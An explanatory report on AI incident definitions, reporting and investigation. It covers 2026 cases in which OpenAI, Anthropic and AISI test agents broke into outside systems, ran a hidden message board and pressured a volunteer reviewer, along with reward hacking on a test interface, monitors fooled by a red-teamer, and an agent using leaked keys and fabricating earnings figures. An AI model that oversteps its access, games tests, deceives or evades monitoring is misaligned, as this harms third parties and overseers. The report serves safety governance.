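# Reporting, response and independent investigation after AI system failures

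## What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm, large or small, or crosses a boundary set by the people responsible for the system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among recent cases a $25.6 million financial scam, explicit deepfakes, and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. When an incident happens, someone has to notice it, tell the people who can act, limit the damage and find out why it happened. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had routines for this. AI companies and their regulators are still building theirs, and do not yet agree on which events to cover.

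An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal someone gave it. It might search the web, write a program, run it and correct it. As Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, this changes what a description of a failure has to contain. One input and one output may be enough to explain the failure of an ordinary AI system, but an agent's failure builds up over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, so the final step alone explains little.

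Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries out the agent's actions and limits what they can reach. A transcript is the step-by-step record of what the agent did in one run. If the company keeps it, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons its way to an action. This text can be blunt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a line from an agent that was using someone else's leaked access token: "This is arguably unauthorized".

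### Incident, hazard and near miss

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, wrote them up for the organisation, drawing on a survey of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. An AI incident, on their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of at least one of these sorts:

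- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms, whereas in an AI incident the harm has happened.

The notes to the list broaden it. Health includes mental health, and property includes an organisation's money and reputation. Deliberate misuse counts as use. Harm during development counts even if nobody has released the system, and the notes give the example of training a model on proprietary material in breach of copyright. Two categories rank above the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves death, serious injury or damage on a comparable scale, and several small incidents can add up to one. A disaster is more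 severe still and may exceed a community's capacity to cope.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim classify them as incidents, which they say fits the safety science literature, and use "hazard" to mean a flaw in the system that exists before any event. In their scheme, the flaw becomes dangerous once the system interacts with the outside world, and may then lead to either a near miss or a "harm event". They call their version a working definition and note that no consensus had emerged as of July 2025.

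*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) finds that definitions of an AI incident are split across the field. The OECD and the EU's AI Act require that harm occurred, while the public incident databases also include events that nearly caused harm or could have. The argument for the broader definition is that a near miss teaches much the same lesson as an accident, with far less harm. Aviation accepted this long ago. Its international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes.

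### Kinds of failure

We can judge how bad an event was by the harm it caused, but to understand what went wrong, it helps to separate four kinds of failure.

In a malfunction, the system does its job badly, as when a self-driving car misreads a road signal and hits something. In misuse, a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, though the system itself may work exactly as its makers intended. Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what the developers or users intend. A misaligned system can be highly competent and still pursue the wrong goal or use the wrong means. In a security breach, an outsider gets into the AI system or tampers with it. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos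 AI model*. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders.

Real events often fit more than one category. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads and obeys them can damage a third party's files. That is a security breach and, for the third party, also a safety failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society at large, but warns that these categories overlap. Its "malfunctions" category is broad enough to include misalignment. The OECD's reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), allows for overlap by letting people tick every link that applies. One of these links is human error, such as a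 developer training on flawed data or an operator configuring the system wrongly.

The label can also be disputed, since it bears on who is at fault. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI described its models' actions as misaligned. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were, but conceded that the distinction is not sharp. A company's interest in the choice of label is one reason to treat the first classification of an incident as provisional.

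### The definitions applied

**A chatbot gives one user dangerous advice.** If the user follows the advice and falls ill, the event is an incident under every definition above. The OECD's definition includes harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", so the event counts even though the user made the final choice. If the user ignores the advice, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under Wei and Heim's. Counting these events is harder than classifying them, because the same model may give the same advice to thousands of people. Sidhu and colleagues list whether that is one incident or many as an open problem.

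**An agent deletes a customer's database.** Nobody disputes that this is an incident, because it harms property. Even if the customer restores everything from a backup, the hours of lost business are a financial harm, which the OECD counts under the same heading as harm to property. The type of failure is less clear. The agent may have misread a command (malfunction) or ignored an instruction to leave the data alone (misalignment), or an operator may have given it deletion rights it never needed.

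**A model cheats on an internal test and harms nobody.** OpenAI describes a real case in which an agent was asked to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface, used it to reach the original package, copied that into its answer and received a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a better score. In its chain of thought, the model asked whether this was allowed, then dropped the question: "but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

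Under the OECD definition this is not an incident, because there was no harm. It is a hazard only if it could plausibly lead to harm, and people will judge that differently. Under Wei and Heim's scheme it is probably a flaw rather than a near miss, since nothing in a properly sealed test could have hurt anyone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, requires at least an alleged "near harm event", so it would exclude this case. But it is an incident if crossing a boundary is enough, because the agent broke through the interface meant to keep it from the answer. The law is no more uniform. California's, for example, covers some kinds of deception by a model before any harm occurs.

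The definitions diverge here because most of them grade an event by its outcome, while cheating matters for what it reveals about the model. OpenAI's review found that complex cheating of this type became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July break-in, that training then reinforced the behaviour, and that this may have made the model readier to use similar techniques later. OpenAI tuned its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight and has not shown that the earlier cheating led to the later behaviour. If it did, a series of events that harmed nobody was the early warning, and a definition based on harm would not have counted any of them as incidents.

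OpenAI reports that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a program's version history. A rule that treats each of these as an incident would make the serious ones hard to find. Asking whether the model crossed a boundary solves much of this problem. Breaking through a security control to get an answer counts as an incident, while looking up one left in plain view is a sign of a badly designed test.

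**An agent under test breaks into another company.** The OECD definition covers development as well as use, so it applies even though the agent was being tested. The break-in counts as an incident if the victim loses money or reputation, or if it exposes people's private data. A break-in that did no damage would be harder to classify, because the list of harms does not include unauthorised access itself.

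Even the clear version can be misapplied in practice. The OECD runs a public monitor that uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards. In its entry on the 2026 break-ins, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, the summary describes agents hacking outside companies. Yet a machine-written label beneath the summary calls the matter a hazard because "no realized harm or incident is described". The explanation refers to an article about future dangers and the need for regulation. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event gets the most common label among its news articles, so articles about the politics can determine the label if they outnumber articles about the event itself.

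### Sharing, reporting, response and investigation

Whether the cheating model counts as an incident depends partly on what one intends to do about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that people conflate three activities that need to be designed separately. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first three rows below follow its scheme, to which this report adds investigation.

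| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Ongoing | Many-way | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After an incident, within a set period | One-way, usually from company to authority | Companies, regulators, oversight bodies |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | At once, when someone identifies the incident | Depends on the case | Internal teams, affected parties |
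| Investigation | Explaining what happened and why | During and after containment, often for weeks | From those who hold the evidence to those who examine it | Company staff, outside experts, public bodies |

In the case of the deleted database, response means cutting off the agent's access and restoring the data. Reporting means telling the authority, if the event meets the legal threshold. The Forum uses "reporting" only for notices to government, but an engineer who alerts the person in charge of safety is also reporting, inside the company. Sharing might come months later, when the developer warns its competitors about the kind of instruction that led the agent to delete the database.

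The Forum worries that a badly designed reporting channel makes other channels less useful. Companies will say less in a sharing forum if what they say there can trigger a legal duty to report. If a report must give the cause before anyone has had time to find it, the authority will receive guesses. A duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. For near misses and other early signals, the Forum prefers voluntary sharing, because broad mandatory triggers would produce more reports than anyone could use.

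These are reasonable points, but they come from the companies that would have to report, and voluntary sharing lets them decide what outsiders learn. Sidhu and colleagues cite the opposite view, that reporting should be mandatory for all incidents and near misses, partly because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe when added together. Under the Forum's approach, the developer would most likely report the cheating model to other developers or to no one.

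The Forum treats the search for causes as part of response, but there is a good case for separating them. To stop the damage, responders may have to wipe or rebuild the machines that hold the evidence investigators need to find the root cause, meaning the condition in training, design or operation without which the failure would not have happened. Investigators may also need to assess the response itself. For agents, Sidhu and colleagues point to a framework that sorts causes into three groups: the system (its training data, for example), its circumstances (the tools it could reach, or instructions an attacker planted) and its errors in handling the task, such as misinterpreting a request.

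Investigation also differs from testing before release, which tries to provoke failures that someone has already thought of under controlled conditions. An investigation works backwards from a failure that has happened, which may well be one nobody had thought of. A periodic audit follows a schedule and compares a company's practice with a standard, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An audit can quickly become an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records of 141,006 test runs. It knew of no incident of its own, and the search looked much like an audit. Within a day the company had found three break-ins and was investigating them.

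## How OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their 2026 incidents

A company responding to an AI incident has roughly eight things to do, in this order:

1. Detect it, through monitoring, an alert member of staff or an outsider's complaint.
2. Contain it, by stopping the agents and cutting off their access.
3. Preserve the records, including transcripts, system logs, prompts and the exact version of the model.
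4. Notify the people and organisations affected, so that they can protect themselves.
5. Notify the authorities, where the law or the gravity of the event calls for it.
6. Reconstruct what happened and why.
7. Correct the conditions that allowed it.
8. Publish an account that others can learn from.

In practice the steps overlap, and a team may have to contain an incident twice if it proves larger than it looked. The order still matters, because cleaning up can destroy evidence and responders who correct a fault before they understand it may correct the wrong one. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal published for criticism, recommends spending the first six hours preserving evidence, because the company has the fastest access to it and also strong motives to settle on a convenient story. It also recommends that the first reports separate what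 investigators observed from what they inferred.

### OpenAI: the warnings before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model for internal use only. The research model carried out most of the break-in.

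OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem earlier. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in May on an internal server meant to supply them with software packages. By May 26, some had used the same server to reach the internet, which was off limits to them. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. Agents also used strangers' leaked Hugging Face login tokens that month, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

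On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not say why. One plausible reason is that the staff took the agents' behavior as a sign that the test was working, since it was a test of hacking.

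A week later, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the server out. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the server without the flaw, reported the flaw to the software's vendor, and let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7. The security repair was quick and orderly, but the leaders of the response did not know that agents had been cooperating through a message board, although a team had seen the activity in May and responders had seen it again in June. Responders had fixed the flaw before working out how the agents were using it. By July 8, agents had found a new route to the internet and built a new message board.

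### From the break-in to the first disclosure

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's timeline puts the first hostile action on July 9 and the last on July 13, after its security team cut off network access. Most of the damage came over the weekend of July 11 and 12. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

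Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real signals from noise. It closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It told the public on July 16. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was involved.

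While reconstructing the attack, Hugging Face's staff submitted the records to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days they would have expected. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

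When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the company did not know that its own agents were the attackers. It was asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents took full control of an underlying machine and read 956 items from a store of credentials.

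The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because its attacker had used them. OpenAI realised from this exchange that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

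OpenAI went public just one day later, on July 21, so its first account was thin. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. The post left out the warnings of May, June and early July, as well as the message board, which OpenAI first described at Black Hat on August 5. OpenAI also called the research model "pre-release", then clarified on July 28 that it had never intended to release it. The same update disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. In the original post, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems six days before.

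The post's tone also drew criticism. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had a point, since the headline presented the event as a partnership with Hugging Face and part of the text invited defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that by July 24, executives at other AI companies were asking for more detail, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On July 25, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber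 defence.

### Shutting down the model

Stopping the test did not fully contain the model. OpenAI reported that it had shut down its research model family and locked the weights by July 23. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it. On July 28, it announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. A day later, it shut down another version from the same family, which had been in light use. AI developers save many copies of a model at different points in training, so an order to disable the model has to cover all of them.

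The security company CrowdStrike, working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, helped check what the agents had done on OpenAI's network, on Hugging Face's and elsewhere. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The only public account of who inside OpenAI noticed what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

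Neither the July post nor the August report mentions notifying any authority. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement five days before OpenAI's disclosure, without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

### OpenAI's report and its promises

The August 26 report fills most of the gaps in the first account. It includes the early warnings described above and a timeline accurate to the minute. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI put this more strongly in a summary posted the same day, saying the signals "should have" done so.

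The Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists what was still missing from OpenAI's report: the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, any code, and the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's own technical report does include code. The complaint about messages applies only to OpenAI's technical report, since the summary quotes several. The prompt is a more serious omission. In the Anthropic and British cases below, what the prompt included or left out about the limits of the exercise mattered a good deal. Readers of OpenAI's report cannot tell whether it also mattered in OpenAI's case.

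The most important change OpenAI promised concerns decisions like the one on June 27. Monitors now read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test went on unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and is revising its response plan to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

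For containment, OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

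OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight. Earlier detection alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI had alerts on June 27 and July 5 and people investigated both. The 30-minute rule addresses this weakness if responders treat an ambiguous case as a reason to pause.

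### Anthropic: three break-ins found in old records

Nobody at Anthropic had noticed its incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and as far as Anthropic knew, neither had the victims. Anthropic began reading old test transcripts on Thursday, July 23. It stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, after the first signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified the victims and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. It published its account on July 30.

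The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so it was online, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

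The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected them, and on July 30 it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic sent the notices three days after finding the incidents, and two of those days were a weekend. It gives no reason for the delay. Even a short delay can harm victims, because they have no reason to change their passwords until they know about a break-in.

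Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that in early August OpenAI also disclosed an incident in a misconfigured test environment run by the testing company Irregular. Irregular said it had fixed the faults. When several developers use the same testing company, one mistake there can let more than one developer's models out of the test environment, and a developer that searches only its own records will see only part of the problem.

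### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its July account, Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models because, it said, Claude had mostly mistaken the real systems it encountered for part of a simulation. The company also expressed "cautious optimism" because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By August 31, Anthropic had partly moved away from this position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment. On September 9, Anthropic published a full assessment and abandoned the July explanation. It conceded that it had been wrong to treat Claude's statements as sufficient proof of what the model believed.

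The new diagnosis rests partly on resampling, in which researchers return to a chosen point in a transcript, change the evidence the model sees and let it continue from there. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its environment was simulated, better evidence that it was real should have stopped it. In most versions it still attacked, though it more readily acknowledged that someone might be harmed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

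In another experiment, researchers showed single outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. So the model could read the evidence correctly but tended to misread it in the middle of the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. It calls the second failure, a readiness to do harm to finish a task, recklessness.

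The same treatment gave different results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. The internal research model had been the encouraging example in July because it stopped its attack, but it carried on in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

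Studies of the models' internal activity found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal representations. Anthropic also found no single root cause in training. In August, it had suggested that the problem came partly from faulty training tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating or can easily cheat on. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce reckless behaviour. But the rate of biased reasoning did not rise over the course of Anthropic's real training runs, which suggests that biased reasoning, at least, has another source.

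The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and had missed a set in which the models had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering records for METR's review of the incidents. It then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In the Opus 4.7 case, the model had also deleted records at the victim company, which the July account did not mention.

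### Anthropic's corrective measures

After the July findings, Anthropic temporarily paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused on August 31. A new classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious, now monitors the cybersecurity tests as they run. It blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

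Anthropic has also asked outside testers to agree to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the run live. Prompts should set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out not to be sealed, but a model that discovers a description is false may start to doubt everything else about the situation, as Claude perhaps did.

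These measures are better at containing the behaviour than at eliminating it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught behaviour of this kind. Another set of new monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's new system examines actions as well as reasoning, which should help, but a model that deceives itself in its reasoning can still mislead anyone who relies on that reasoning, including an automated monitor.

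### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in the same weeks. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

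AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped, but it had not told them what they must not do there. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn users.

The activity began the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5, and ended two days before Anthropic published them. Neither organisation mentions a private warning between those dates in its public post. A warning might have led AISI to reconsider giving this model an open connection, although OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 evidently had not.

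### How the responses compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before detection | Nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's machines until OpenAI made the link; staff had seen warning signs in May | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents; about seven months for the fourth | Three days |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face; OpenAI's monitoring later caught activity on its own network | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's security monitoring |
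| Notice to those affected | The day OpenAI made the link | Three days after finding the first three incidents | Before publication, within a week |
| First public account | One day after making the link | Six days after finding the incidents | Seven days after the alert |
| Missing from that account | Early warnings, the message board, accounts on other services | A fourth incident, deleted records, the models' biased reasoning | What the agents believed about their situation, which AISI left open |

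Detection was the weakest step at both companies. Once they knew what had happened, they told the victims within days and the public within a week. Before that, the agents had gone unnoticed, or people had seen them without understanding what they were seeing. Not all victims noticed the agents either. Hugging Face caught them while they were still active, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had seen the intruder. AISI found its problem quickly because an agent used a network that disguises where traffic comes from, which set off a general security alarm. AISI says it had nothing in place to monitor the test as it ran.

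A company can publish what its agents did within days and leave the explanation open until someone has tested it, which is Xiyue's separation of observation from inference. Anthropic blames its July mistake partly on wanting to publish quickly, but the facts in its July account, such as the dates and what the models did, have mostly held up. It had to withdraw a theory about what the models believed. AISI took one day longer and faced the same question, but said it could not yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

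OpenAI's first account had a different weakness. An on-call team had investigated the message board in June, so the company already had the information on July 21, even if the people writing the post did not. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to ask other teams what they had seen.

### Disabling the model or keeping it as evidence

Containment and preservation conflict when the model to be contained is also the main piece of evidence. A model that has broken out of one sandbox may break out of the next, and staff might run any copy they can still access without proper safeguards, which is a reason to shut it down at once. But transcripts record only what the model did and wrote, so investigators have to run it again to find out what it would have done with a different prompt or better information. Xiyue's proposal combines these conflicting aims in a single step, which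 is to pause access to the model where possible while establishing whether it reliably repeats the behaviour.

If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 in July, it would still have had the records, but it would not have corrected the mistaken explanation it first drew from them.

The obvious compromise is to withdraw the model from ordinary use but keep a copy that a few people can run under strict conditions. OpenAI could still do this, because it encrypted the research model and restricted access to it instead of deleting it. Besides the weights, investigators need the prompts, tools and settings. The settings include how long the model was allowed to reason, which matters because OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. For the Hugging Face break-in, investigators would also have to recreate the board, since the agents influenced one another through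 it.

The safest way to rerun an incident is to simulate the outside world, so that an attack hits nothing real. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The company is therefore cautious about using the results to draw conclusions about behaviour on the real internet. Investigators would learn more from a more realistic rerun, but it would also bring back some of the original danger.

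OpenAI based its published explanation of its agents' behavior mostly on transcripts and training records. It also built a test to measure how often models attack infrastructure under different safeguards, but it does not report editing and rerunning the July transcripts, as Anthropic did with its own. OpenAI's agents were often frank about breaking the rules, so there is less reason to suspect that their reasoning hid what they were doing, but checking this would require running the research model again.

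## How failures are noticed and reported inside a company

OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the break-in, but what they saw did not reach anyone who acted on it. For a warning sign to lead to action, someone has to write it down, judge how serious it is and pass it to a person who can stop the work.

### Where the first signals come from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company plans to comply with frontier AI laws, lists the ways it may learn of a safety incident: automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Within a company, most signs of failure come from monitors that watch agents at work, from staff, or from later searches of stored transcripts.

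Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's actions or reasoning and flag anything suspicious. To test how hard they are to beat, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because they have to reason in text to do difficult things.

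That conclusion is based on models from early 2026 and may not hold for later models. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in its own tests that the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

Staff can notice problems that nobody thought to monitor for. The package server crashed under agents' traffic, which led OpenAI's responders to discover that the agents had taken it over. Searches of old transcripts can find problems that both monitors and staff missed, as Anthropic's searches did. OpenAI has AI models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and look for points where the user's mood worsens. The models then assess whether ChatGPT caused the change. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a problem.

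These searches can produce more cases than anyone has time to read. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a search of 8,600 transcripts of coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from the researchers' internal traffic. In 1.9% of the public sessions, the agent had seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, a million sessions would contain 19,000 such cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September 2026.

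### What to write down

An incident record should let someone who was not there judge what happened and, if necessary, run it again. It needs at least:

- the exact model version, the prompt, and the tools and permissions the agent had;
- the full transcript, with logs from every system the agent touched, since the model's own account may be wrong;
- when the behaviour began, when someone noticed it, and how;
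- any outside people or systems it reached, so that the company can warn them;
- the severity grade, who assigned it and why;
- every decision that followed, including a decision to carry on, with a name and a reason;
- links to earlier events that look similar.

The last two are easy to skip when people are busy, but they might have changed the outcome at OpenAI. A link to the May sightings would have shown the staff on call on June 27 that agents had been using the same server for at least a month.

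OpenAI's framework requires investigators to determine an incident's root cause, scope and impact. This can take weeks, so staff should be able to open a record before it is done. But incidents are hard to compare later if their records have little detail. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, notes that many of the public accounts it relied on had too little detail to grade easily.

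### Grading severity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the report, METR catalogued 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 come from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Three of the public incidents appear in an OpenAI blog post and 21 in Anthropic's system cards, which are the reports it publishes about new models.

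METR rates each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user, discouraging checks or erasing evidence.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring. In the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI grader then ranks the incidents within each tier. It considers how hard an act of overreach would be for a human to carry out, and how hard a deception would be to discover reliably.

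Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if the companies had applied it. But Anthropic had the transcript of its earliest break-in for about seven months before anyone found it.

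The catalogue cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR chose its own 18 cases because they looked the most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. The large number of cases from Anthropic may mean only that the company publishes more detail. METR also warns that companies may have had much worse incidents that they missed or did not report.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six further incidents in September, the earliest from October. One of them shows how the two scales could guide a response. METR has not graded it, so the grades and response levels below are only an illustration.

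A model that could not get a company's earnings data searched public code on GitHub for API keys (the passwords that programs use to access a service) that other people had exposed by mistake. It also tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the data, it made up the figures.

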